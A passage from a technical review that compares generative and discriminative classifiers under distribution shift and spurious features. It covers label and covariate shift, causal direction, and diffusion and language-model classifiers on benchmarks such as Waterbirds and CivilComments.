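Accurate estimates do not guarantee accurate classification, because small errors in d terms can add up. Ng and Jordan therefore also assume that the weighted sum usually lies far from the decision threshold. This holds if a fixed fraction of the features differ between the classes and the features are not too strongly correlated within each class. The artificial data of Li and colleagues, with two informative features among about a thousand, are far from meeting this condition, so the theorem does not explain why LDA did well there with 16 examples.

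LDA also does not assume independence, and its covariance matrix has no inverse when there are fewer than about d examples. Ng and Jordan use this to explain why Bradley Efron's earlier comparison of logistic regression with a Gaussian classifier of this type found only a slight difference in efficiency. Modelling p(x|y) is therefore not enough to obtain the fast rate, which depends on assuming independence. Modern language models and diffusion models do not assume independent features, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to learn as fast.

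Ng and Jordan tested their predictions on 15 standard datasets, averaging results across 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes tended to do better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the number grew. The exceptions were mostly datasets too small to show logistic regression catching up.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theorem from two classes to any fixed number. They also analysed logistic regression trained on the log-loss, as it is in practice, whereas the original proof assumed it minimised training errors directly. In their experiments, they trained naive Bayes and logistic regression classifiers on the output features of seven frozen, pretrained image networks. On CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, naive Bayes always needed fewer training examples to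 approach its limiting accuracy than logistic regression needed to approach its own. But naive Bayes was more accurate at small sample sizes in only about half of the cases, mostly with networks pretrained on labels or captions. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the features from these networks separate the classes better than features from networks pretrained on images alone.

All of these are in-distribution results. They also concern average error, which can be low even when a classifier fails on a small group.

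### Replacing the class frequencies

Under label shift, a generative classifier only has to replace p(y). Writing p′ for probabilities after the shift, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give the correction:

p′(y|x) = p(x|y) p′(y) / p′(x),

where p′(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p′(y) over all classes.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.30 probability of influenza in a month when 10% of patients have it. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, up from 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, before anyone examined the patient. The symptoms multiplied the odds by 3.86, which is the ratio p(x|influenza) / p(x|no influenza). In a month when half of all patients have influenza, the odds start at 1 and the same symptoms raise them to 3.86. The corrected probability is 3.86/4.86, or about 0.79.

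This calculation used only the model's output and the two class frequencies. A discriminative model can therefore make the same correction, by multiplying each p(y|x) by p′(y)/p(y) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For this to work, the model must be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the patients it gives a probability of 0.30 have influenza.

Generative classifiers can fail this requirement too. If a clinic records the same symptom twice under different names, naive Bayes counts it as two independent pieces of evidence. In the example, it would square the ratio of 3.86 to get 14.9, and its predicted probability for the month with more influenza would be 0.94 instead of 0.79.

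If nobody knows the new class frequencies, unlabelled inputs can reveal them, provided that different mixes of the classes always produce different distributions of inputs. Suppose that a classifier flags 80% of patients with influenza and 10% of the others. If it now flags 45% of all patients, and q is the fraction with influenza, then

0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.45,

which gives q = 0.5. The classifier here can be generative or discriminative, because the calculation needs only its error rates.

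The correction does not help against shortcuts, because it replaces only p(y). If cows start to appear on beaches, the distribution of photographs within the class "cow" changes, and the p(x|y) that a generative classifier has learned becomes outdated.

### When only the inputs change

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Whether training needs to account for which inputs will become more common depends on whether the model family contains the true p(y|x).

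For example, let y = x² exactly, and let x be either 1 or 2. In training, 90% of the inputs are 1, and after the shift 90% are 2. The model y = θx is misspecified. Least squares gives θ = 1.31 on the training data, so the model predicts 2.6 at x = 2, where the right answer is 4. The best θ for the shifted inputs is 1.97, which gives a prediction of 3.9. The model y = θx² includes the true function, so least squares gives θ = 1 both in training and after the shift.

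A common remedy for a misspecified model is to weight each training example by

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x).

In the example, training with a weight of 9 on inputs of 2 and 1/9 on inputs of 1 gives θ = 1.97. This weighting is a use for a model of the inputs, but it requires the distribution of the shifted inputs as well as that of the training inputs.

The classical analysis of this method is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It studies maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that give the training labels the highest probability, and weighted versions of it. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023), Shimodaira proved that ordinary maximum likelihood is the best of these methods in very large samples if the model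 is well specified. In that case, weighting uses the data less efficiently because it can let a few examples dominate the fit.

In *Lecture 3* (2024), Tian gives a short argument for why a correct model needs no weights. At any input x, the true parameters θ* and any other parameters θ satisfy

E[log p_θ*(y|x)] − E[log p_θ(y|x)] = KL( p_θ*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x) ) ≥ 0,

where the average is over the true labels at x, and the KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. The true parameters are therefore at least as good as any others at every single input, so they are also the best for any mix of inputs.

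Ge and colleagues went further by comparing maximum likelihood with every possible method. For a well-specified model and n training examples, with n large enough, they proved that its excess loss on the shifted inputs is at most of the order of

Tr( I_test I_train⁻¹ ) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The Fisher information I measures how precisely labels determine the parameters, given a distribution of inputs. The trace (Tr) is large when predictions on the shifted inputs depend on parameters that the training inputs left uncertain. In linear regression with d features and standard normal training inputs, moving the mean of the inputs by a distance a gives a trace of d + a². With 100 features, a shift of 10 doubles the bound, and a shift of 30 multiplies it by ten.

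They also proved a matching lower bound on the error of any method. The bound holds for each fixed pair of training and test input distributions, so it applies even to a method designed with perfect knowledge of both. Modelling the inputs can therefore bring little improvement over label-only training when the conditional model is correct and the theorem's other conditions hold.

Some of those conditions are hard to meet with large neural networks. The training data must determine every parameter. If every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand, we can't tell from the labels whether the animal or the ground matters, so the condition fails. The sample must also be very large. For logistic regression with 100 features and no shift, the proof requires about 100 million examples, although Ge and colleagues admit that this threshold may not be tight.

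Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are so flexible that they come close to being well specified. But with models this flexible, many parameter settings usually fit the training data equally well. For misspecified models, they prove that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer where weighted maximum likelihood converges to the right one.

### The direction of cause and effect

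The lower bound also depends on Ge and colleagues' setup, which fixes the input distributions and lets the parameters of p(y|x) vary, so p(x) carries no information about p(y|x). Schölkopf and colleagues argue that p(x) can carry such information in real tasks, but only if the label causes the input.

Their argument rests on an assumption of independent mechanisms. If C causes E, they assume that the process that turns C into E, p(E|C), contains no information about p(C). A change in one is then no reason to expect a change in the other. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) writes the two possible directions as

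- causal learning: y = f(x, noise);
- anticausal learning: x = f(y, noise).

Predicting RNA splicing is an example of causal learning. Cells copy a gene into RNA, cut out certain stretches and join the rest. A model that predicts the cuts from the genetic sequence predicts an effect from its cause. Two species may have sequences with different statistics but similar splicing machinery, so p(y|x) should carry over from one to the other. A better description of which sequences occur, p(x), would not show where the machinery cuts them.

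Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7, for example, produces the image. The mechanism is now p(x|y), and p(x) is a mixture of ten such distributions, one for each digit. Suppose that some measurement of the image averages −2 for one digit and +2 for another, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and that the two digits are equally common. A large collection of unlabelled images would show two humps with a dip at zero, which is the best place for the decision boundary. A few labelled examples would be enough to show which hump belongs to which digit.

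For anticausal tasks, which predict causes from effects, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling p(x|y) and deriving p(y|x) by Bayes' rule, because p(y|x) changes whenever p(y) does. This is a direct argument for generative classifiers, and it may apply widely, since *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that many machine-learning classifiers seem to be anticausal.

However, anticausal tasks are not necessarily easier under a shift. Although p(x) is informative in anticausal learning, there is no general reason for p(y|x) to stay the same when the inputs change. It should stay the same in causal learning, where p(x) is uninformative.

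The 2012 paper draws its evidence from published studies of semi-supervised learning, in which unlabelled inputs supplement the labelled examples, and proves no theorems. If its argument is right, unlabelled inputs should help in anticausal tasks but not in causal ones. Among 31 regression datasets, Schölkopf and colleagues judged seven to be anticausal and nine to be causal before they analysed the results. Unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference on the causal ones (p = 0.65).

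The first of these p-values is the smallest their test can return with seven datasets, but the sample is tiny and the sorting relied on judgement. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar findings in language processing. These studies test whether p(x) is informative when the distribution does not shift, so they support only part of the case for robustness.

Many real tasks are also hard to classify by whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. In CivilComments, annotators read a comment and then judge whether it is toxic, so the text causes the label. On this account, p(x) should not help, but a generative classifier did much better on the worst group in Li and colleagues' experiment. In a photograph, an animal's species causes its shape, but grass and cows appear together for another reason, such as the farmer's choice of where to keep them. Schölkopf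 and colleagues assume there are no such hidden common causes when they derive their recommendations.

Inputs can also include both causes and effects of the label, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from risk factors and symptoms. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) develops a method for this case, where unlabelled data are useful because some of the inputs are effects of the label. The method requires knowing which features are causes and which are effects, but the paper points out that assuming covariate shift already implies something about causes.

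### What robustness to many shifts requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system without any causal knowledge cannot adapt to a wide range of shifts.

Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff. The decision may be a predicted label and the payoff its accuracy. A causal Bayesian network describes the environment, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. A shift is either an intervention that changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to 0 or flipping its value, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

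If the agent decides optimally under every such shift, then in almost all environments where the right decision depends on the distribution, one can reconstruct the part of the network that affects the payoff from the agent's decisions alone. If its expected payoff is always within δ of the optimum, the decisions yield an approximate network, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, anyone who has the causal network can work out good decisions under these shifts.

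The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose the agent has to guess whether Y is 0 or 1, and Y is 1 with some probability q above one half. An observer who does not know q can find it by setting Y to 0 with probability r and otherwise leaving it alone. The probability that Y is 1 becomes (1 − r)q, and the agent's best guess changes when this falls below one half. If the guess changes at r = 0.375, then q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. To find the arrows in the causal graph, the observer repeats the test while also setting another variable, X. If the guess changes at a different r when X is 1 than when X is 0, then X is a cause of Y.

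Richens and Everitt say that an agent has "learned" a causal model when its decisions across all the shifts contain the same information as the model. The agent need not store anything that looks like a causal diagram. Their theorem also requires the agent to perform well under interventions on every variable in the environment. The decisions of a classifier that is robust only to new backgrounds would contain much less information about the causal model.

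An ordinary classifier, whether generative or discriminative, does not satisfy the premise. It gives the same answer to the same input under every shift, but the best answer can change. For example, the patient's probability of influenza is 0.30 in one month and 0.79 in another. To adapt, the classifier needs some information about the shift.

The original proof excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its payoff by changing the environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later extension to such tasks. The paper starts from a causal model and shows how an agent can plan when it is unsure of both the current state and which shift has occurred, so it illustrates how useful a causal model is but not how an agent could learn one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result about agents that can pursue many goals. The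 result does not extend to agents concerned only with immediate outcomes, which need not learn how the environment moves from one state to the next.

None of these theorems shows that a model will learn the causal structure by fitting observational data, meaning data collected without interventions. Richens and Everitt start from an agent that is already robust and infer that it has a causal model. A generative model starts from the data, and the same data can fit different causal structures. For example, let X and Y each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them agree 90% of the time. Either one could be the cause of the other:

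| | Y causes X | X causes Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that X and Y agree in the observed data | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability that Y = 1 after someone sets X to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A generative model that has learned p(x,y) perfectly gives the data the same likelihood in both cases, so its training objective does not favour the true structure. Richens and Everitt make this point and add that training on many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but that no agent can learn one if its training data do not determine it.

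Further assumptions or data can sometimes show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. One assumption is that the effect equals a function of its cause plus independent noise. Schölkopf and colleagues note that a model of this form usually fits in only one direction, except when the function is linear and the noise is Gaussian. General-purpose generative models are not restricted to this form. Unlabelled inputs from the shifted environment can also help. If an intervention on Y changes the distribution of X, Y must be a cause of X, but a developer can observe that change only after the shift has happened.

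## Generative classifiers tested on datasets with spurious features

Theory does not settle whether a generative classifier trained on ordinary data will rely on a shortcut. Li and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks, using diffusion models for images and a language model for text. Kasa and colleagues later ran their own test on CivilComments, one of the five, and got the opposite result.

### How a diffusion model classifies an image

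At each step of training a diffusion model, the program takes an image x with label y, draws random noise ε and a noise level t, and mixes image and noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. The network receives x_t and the label, and estimates ε. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate, ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖².

The same error measures how well an image fits a class. For a portrait of a blond man, the label "blond" shifts the network's estimate towards light hair, which lowers the error on the hair. If nearly all the blond people in the training set were women, the label also shifts the estimate towards a woman's face, which raises the error on the face. The classification depends on the sum of these effects over the whole image.

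To classify an image, the program

1. draws 100 noises and adds each of them to a copy of the image;
2. runs the network on all the copies once for each class, supplying that class as the label, and averages the squared errors;
3. chooses the class with the lowest average.

If the average error is 0.0805 under "blond" and 0.0812 under "not blond", the classifier predicts "blond". Some noise samples are much harder to estimate than others, so Li and colleagues use the same 100 samples for every class, and most of that variation cancels in the comparison. The average error is only a stand-in for −log p(x|y), which a diffusion model cannot compute exactly in one run.

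### How a language model classifies a text

An autoregressive language model predicts each token (roughly, a word) from the ones before it. Such models usually begin every text with the same start token. Li and colleagues replace it with a token for the class, so the network models p(x|y) one token at a time, as MADE does one feature at a time.

To classify a comment, the program runs the network once with the "toxic" token in front and once with the "non-toxic" token, and chooses the class that makes the whole comment more likely. For example, a three-word comment might have word probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05 after "toxic", and 0.01, 0.1 and 0.02 after "non-toxic". The products are 0.0001 and 0.00002, so the comment is five times as likely under "toxic".

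This rule leaves out p(y), so it treats the classes as equally common. If only 11% of comments are toxic, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of 5 by 0.11/0.89. That gives odds of 0.62, which changes the answer to "non-toxic". Li and colleagues include p(y) in their general recipe, but for images and text they describe choosing the class with the highest p(x|y).

A generative classifier has to score the input separately for each class, whereas a discriminative model gives the probabilities of all classes in one run. With two possible labels, a text takes two runs and an image takes 200. For FMoW, which has 62 types of building and land use, the first round alone takes 6,200 runs, followed by more for the five leading classes. Li and colleagues say that classification currently takes an impractical amount of computation, particularly with diffusion models. Training is less demanding by comparison,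 taking two or three days on a single graphics processor.

### Results on the five benchmarks

All the classifiers started from random weights, so that neither side would benefit from pretraining. Li and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by class-balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) on in-distribution data. They used no information about the spurious feature or the distribution shift.

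The discriminative approaches included standard training and three methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. These three methods can work without labels for the spurious feature. One trains a deliberately biased network and focuses a second network on the examples that are hard for the first. Another trains a network briefly, then trains a new one with extra copies of the examples that had a high loss. The simplest draws the same number of training examples from each class.

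The "shifted" columns give worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17, and accuracy in the worst world region in later years for FMoW.

| Dataset | Standard, in-distribution | Standard, shifted | Best remedy, shifted | Generative, in-distribution | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
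| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier has the highest accuracy under every shift. Its advantage over standard training ranges from 8 points on CivilComments and FMoW to 47 on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it beats standard training by 19 points but beats the best remedy, sampling equally from each class, by only half a point. That remedy also has higher in-distribution accuracy (94.1%) than the generative classifier.

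The standard result on Waterbirds is unusually low. Puli and colleagues got 70.8% from standard training on the same dataset. The difference probably comes from training on a small dataset without pretraining. Skipping pretraining makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the largest gain in the table is over a weaker baseline than a practitioner would normally use.

### Effective robustness or a better model

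Li and colleagues also plotted in-distribution accuracy against accuracy under the shift for the generative classifiers and many discriminative training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers follow the same trend as the discriminative ones but are more accurate both in distribution and under the shift. They have no effective robustness, so the 47-point gain on Waterbirds is about what the trend would predict from their high in-distribution accuracy.

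On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers lie above the trend, so they have effective robustness. Li and colleagues add Camelyon17 as a possible third case. But the results there are noisy, and a score of 90.8% is within the wide range that Miller and colleagues found for ordinary models.

The plots are also limited because each point for a discriminative model is a separate training run, while the points for a diffusion classifier are successive stages of one run. The diffusion points can show a trend, but not how much it would vary between training runs.

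CelebA and CivilComments are also the two datasets on which sampling the classes equally raised worst-group accuracy, by 18 and 5 points respectively. On the other three, it had no effect or slightly lowered accuracy. In CelebA and CivilComments, one class is much rarer than the other, and leaving p(y) out of a generative classifier favours the rare class much as equal sampling does. Part of the apparent robustness may therefore come from how class frequencies are treated rather than from modelling the inputs. This is an inference from the pattern of results, and Li and colleagues do not test it.

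Class imbalance cannot account for all of the results, because Li and colleagues also tested Living-17 and Entity-30, two image benchmarks with balanced classes. The test images in both show subtypes of each class that are not in the training images, such as other breeds of dog. The diffusion classifiers lay above the trend on both benchmarks, and much further above it on Entity-30. The discriminative results used for comparison came from an earlier paper and included models with stronger augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and adversarial training.

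### Controls for model size and pretraining

The diffusion model has 395 million parameters, while ResNet-50, the smallest of the discriminative image networks, has 26 million. To check whether size explained the results, Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, each with four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. The larger networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 brought no further improvement. Even ResNet-152 has only about 60 million parameters, so these tests don't show how a discriminative network as large as the diffusion model would perform.

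The text experiments are better controlled. The discriminative transformer in the table has 67 million parameters and the generative one has 42 million, so the discriminative model has the advantage in size. When Li and colleagues compared objectives within a single autoregressive architecture, the generative classifier beat the label-only model by 26 points in the worst group. It beat the separate discriminative transformer by only 8 points, so the choice of architecture also matters considerably.

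Pretraining could have affected the image results through the encoder. The diffusion models work on a compressed version of each image, a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell, produced by a network that had been trained on other images. Li and colleagues replaced this network with a simple linear compression of small patches, fitted separately to each dataset. The replacement did better on two of the three datasets they tried, raising accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 from 90.8% to 93.8%, but on Waterbirds worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They conclude that the pretrained encoder has no consistent effect. That is fair across datasets, but on Waterbirds the encoder accounted for more than a third of the generative classifier's gain over standard training.

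Li and colleagues also gave the discriminative side an advantage by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on CelebA after it had been pretrained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs. Its results improved but did not come close to the trend of the generative classifier, which had started from random weights. This is good evidence for CelebA, but they call the comparison preliminary and report it for no other dataset. Waterbirds would have been more informative, because its standard baseline seems to suffer most from the lack of pretraining.

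Samples from the diffusion model give some idea of what it had learned about CelebA. Li and colleagues generated an image for the class "blond" from the same starting noise at several stages of training, and the image from the last stage showed a blond man. They interpreted this as a sign that the model had come to associate hair colour less closely with gender. A single starting noise is weak evidence, and they caution that a model can generate a feature without using it to classify. Good classification also does not require good images, since the classifier already had a class-balanced accuracy of 90% at the earliest stage, when the sample had obvious defects.

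### Film reviews in two styles

Kasa and colleagues added a spurious feature, writing style, to SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, rewrite the sentences in either the slang of young internet users or mock-Shakespearean English, while keeping the sentiment. In the strongest version, 90% of the positive training sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English. In the weakest, the split was 50/50, so style did not predict sentiment. At test time, they assigned the styles at random.

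One experiment compared BERT, a discriminative model that reads the whole sentence at once, with GPT-2, an autoregressive model trained as a generative classifier with the label before the text. GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy at every strength of the shortcut. At 90/10, it scored close to zero, against about 27% for BERT.

Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. This figure cannot come from a test set with four equal groups, because a model that fails completely on one of them is right at most 75% of the time. It does fit data with the training set's 90/10 pairing, where a rule based on style alone is right 90% of the time. If the figure comes from such data, GPT-2 relied almost entirely on style, and BERT relied on it nearly as much.

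Poor modelling of Shakespearean English could also lower GPT-2's accuracy. Kasa and colleagues argue that this would affect positive and negative sentences alike, not just the group in which style and sentiment conflict. However, their range of pairing strengths includes the 50/50 split, where a gap cannot come from a shortcut. The gap's steady widening as the pairing grew stronger is better evidence of a shortcut.

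Style may be an especially hard case for a generative classifier because it shows in almost every word. In a correct model of the 90/10 data, once the opening words have revealed the style, later archaic words are equally likely under either label, so style changes the odds by a factor of nine in total. If an imperfect model makes each of 20 archaic words 1.2 times as likely under "negative", the combined factor is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. Naive Bayes makes the same mistake when it counts the same evidence twice. This explanation is untested, but it would also account for the smaller gap on CivilComments, where the spurious feature is usually a word or two naming a group of people.

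### Comments about groups of people

CivilComments marks whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as "female", "Muslim" or "Black". Kasa and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on its 269,000 training comments. Two are pseudo-generative. One is GPT-2 with the label after the text, and the other is a masked model, which learns to fill in hidden words and treats the label as one of them. The small, medium and large versions started from random weights. Each cell gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

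| Model | Small (3.3 million parameters) | Medium (30.3 million) | Large (120.4 million) | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 91.6% / 38.1% | 91.7% / 43.3% | 91.9% / 42.2% | 93.0% / 44.8% |
| GPT-2, generative | 88.6% / 0.0% | 89.7% / 27.1% | 90.0% / 36.7% | 88.3% / 32.8% |
| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 89.3% / 3.8% | 91.6% / 52.9% | 92.1% / 54.0% | 92.5% / 40.6% |
| Masked, pseudo-generative | 88.6% / 0.0% | 92.3% / 48.3% | 92.1% / 44.2% | 92.5% / 50.0% |

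The generative classifier has lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size. The pseudo-generative GPT-2 does best among the medium and large models, reaching 54.0% at the larger size. Kasa and colleagues conclude that how a model produces its answer matters, because a pseudo-generative model only has to predict one label token instead of scoring the entire comment under each class. All the results come from one random seed, so differences of a few points mean little.

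The zeros in the first column probably don't show reliance on a shortcut. Two small models have the same overall accuracy, 88.6%, and the same worst-group accuracy, 0%. A classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would get these scores if 88.6% of the comments were non-toxic, because it would be wrong about every toxic comment.

Kasa and colleagues also report a third score, weighted F1, which supports this inference. The F1 for each class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the fraction of comments given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the fraction of the class that the model finds. Weighted F1 averages these scores in proportion to class size. If 88.64% of comments are non-toxic, always answering "non-toxic" gives a precision of 0.8864 and a recall of 1 for that class, so its F1 is 0.940. The F1 for toxic comments is zero, so the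 weighted average is 0.8864 × 0.940, or 0.833, which is the score of both small models. They seem not to have learned to detect toxicity, so the first column provides little evidence about shortcuts.

Without that column, the generative classifier trails BERT by 16 points for the medium models, 5.5 for the large ones and 12 for the pretrained ones.

### Why the results on CivilComments disagree

Both groups compared placing the label before the text with placing it after, in models of the same architecture. Moving the label to the front raised worst-group accuracy from 35.4% to 61.4% in Li and colleagues' experiment, but lowered it from 54.0% to 36.7% in Kasa and colleagues' large GPT-2.

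The difference between BERT and GPT-2 cannot explain this reversal, because the reversal does not involve BERT. Pretraining cannot explain it either, because the models of Li and colleagues and the large GPT-2 all started from random weights. Pretraining lowered the worst-group accuracy of both versions of GPT-2, but the pseudo-generative version still scored higher.

A more likely reason is how each group chose which models to keep. Kasa and colleagues kept the three checkpoints with the highest weighted F1, whereas Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy. These criteria can favour different models when one class is much larger than the other. The table shows this for two hypothetical classifiers and a baseline that always gives the same answer, on data where 88.64% of comments are non-toxic.

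| Classifier | Right on non-toxic | Right on toxic | Overall accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 60% | 91.0% | 77.5% | 0.910 |
| Strict | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.831 |
| Always "non-toxic" | 100% | 0% | 88.6% | 50.0% | 0.833 |

The strict classifier has higher class-balanced accuracy than the cautious one, but a lower weighted F1 than a program that never flags anything. Li and colleagues' generative classifier, with an overall accuracy of 79.8%, resembles the strict one. It misclassified 20.2% of all comments, which is more than the share that are toxic, so it must often have flagged harmless ones. Kasa and colleagues' procedure would probably have discarded such a model. Their large generative classifier has an accuracy of 90.0%, closer to that of the cautious one, and the worst group for a cautious classifier is usually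 a group of toxic comments.

The treatment of p(y) has a similar effect. With equal priors, a generative classifier labels a comment toxic whenever the comment is more likely under the toxic class than under the non-toxic one. At the true class frequencies, this means flagging every comment whose probability of being toxic is above about 11%, whereas a discriminative model normally flags those above 50%. The lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also produces more false alarms. This could explain both the fall in in-distribution accuracy that Li and colleagues observed and some of the rise in worst-group accuracy, even if the models had learned the same things about shortcuts.

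Kasa and colleagues also say that their rule assumes equal priors, but the sum in their formula starts with the label token. If their program also included that token, it added a learned p(y) to the score, which would move the log-odds by about 2 towards "non-toxic". This shift may be small beside the evidence from the words in a long comment, so it is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

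The training methods differed too. Li and colleagues tried several learning rates, weight decays and dropout rates for their generative classifier and compared them by the likelihood of the data. Kasa and colleagues used one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for all their text models. That rate is normal for fine-tuning a pretrained network but very low for training from random weights, which may be why two of the small models learned nothing useful. Early stopping by weighted F1 could also have ended their training too soon, because a constant answer already scores 0.833.

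The results on CivilComments are poor evidence for either side until someone separates these causes. That would require training both kinds of model with both recipes, then varying each model's threshold and comparing worst-group accuracy at the same rate of false alarms. If the generative classifier's advantage in Li and colleagues' experiment disappeared, the threshold would have been responsible.

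### Tests by other groups

In 2022, *Chroma-VAE* reported that generative models alone are not enough to prevent shortcut learning, even though their training rewards a fuller representation of the data. The paper uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Shortcuts tend to take up very little of this list, so the method first trains a classifier on a small part of it, where the shortcut collects. It then trains a second classifier on the rest to avoid the shortcut.

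Medical images are a natural place to look for independent evidence, because scanners and hospitals leave traces that can act as shortcuts. Stanley, Forkert and Wilms studied whether a diffusion-based classifier avoids shortcuts in synthetic brain images, and described their 2025 study in its title as an initial investigation. Kasa and colleagues cite it as one source of the growing belief that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts.

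*Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* describes SimBA, a tool that generates the same artificial brain with and without a chosen distortion. Researchers therefore know exactly where the shortcut is, and any change in a classifier's answers must come from the distortion. The distortions do not imitate any real group of patients, so a classifier that ignores them might still rely on messier shortcuts in hospital data.

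Favero et al. (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, found diffusion classifiers competitive in accuracy with leading discriminative models on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, including when they trained the diffusion models from scratch. Competitive accuracy is a weaker claim than robustness, but *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* also tests its diffusion classifier, CytoDiffusion, on images that were made differently from the training images. This is a domain shift like the one in Camelyon17, and it does not isolate a known spurious feature as Waterbirds and the rewritten film reviews do.

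## Image generators used as classifiers

Li and colleagues trained each of their diffusion classifiers from scratch on one benchmark. The same procedure, which picks the class whose label gives the lowest denoising error, can turn an existing image generator into a classifier. Researchers have tested such classifiers on natural shifts, such as sketches or snow, and on adversarial perturbations, which an attacker designs to cause errors. The results differ between these two kinds of test.

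### A generator trained only on ImageNet

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, tested DiT, a diffusion model that generates an image for a given ImageNet class. They compared it with seven discriminative networks, four ResNets and three vision transformers (ViTs). All eight models were trained on ImageNet alone, so none had the advantage of extra data. According to the project page, DiT was trained with no regularisation and no augmentation except random horizontal flips. Two of the researchers later worked on the five-benchmark study of shortcuts.

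Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues reported strong effective robustness on three shifted test sets, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual positions and settings) and ImageNet-A (photographs that are hard for standard networks). *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) later reported more mixed results on five shifted versions of ImageNet. Generative classifiers beat ResNets on ImageNet-A, and DiT did well on sketches. Discriminative models did better on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions.

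ImageNet-A is a questionable test for comparing different kinds of model, because its creators kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 25% of new photographs, and a test set keeps only the first one's errors. The first scores 0% on that set. The second also scores 0% if it makes the same errors, but 75% if its errors are unrelated to the first's. A generative classifier could therefore do well on ImageNet-A just by making different errors from a ResNet-50. This weakens the evidence from ImageNet-A, but it can't explain DiT's result on sketches.

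Chen and colleagues' own classifier also suggests that modelling p(x|y) is not enough to make a classifier robust. It uses a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which converts an image into 680 tokens and predicts them from coarse to fine. One run per class gives the likelihood of the tokens, whereas a diffusion classifier must average many noisy estimates. On 100 ImageNet classes, an improved version of the VAR classifier came within one percentage point of the accuracy of DiT, a diffusion model, with 89 times less computation. But Chen and colleagues did not find the level of robustness that others had reported for diffusion classifiers.

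The tokens may partly explain the weaker robustness under natural shifts. When Chen and colleagues added slight noise to an image's internal representation, the reconstructed picture looked almost the same, but 69% of its tokens changed, and so did its estimated likelihood. Averaging the likelihood over several noisy copies improved accuracy. The researchers did not test whether this instability causes the weaker robustness.

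### Shape, texture and human errors

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three generators trained on images with captions. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, and Parti is autoregressive. To classify an image, the researchers scored it under the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by each class name. They used 17 datasets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, blurred images and images with added noise. They compared the results with those from 52 discriminative models and from 90 people, who had made 85,120 judgements in a laboratory.

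One dataset sets shape against texture, for example in a picture with the outline of a dog and the surface of a clock. Shape bias is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

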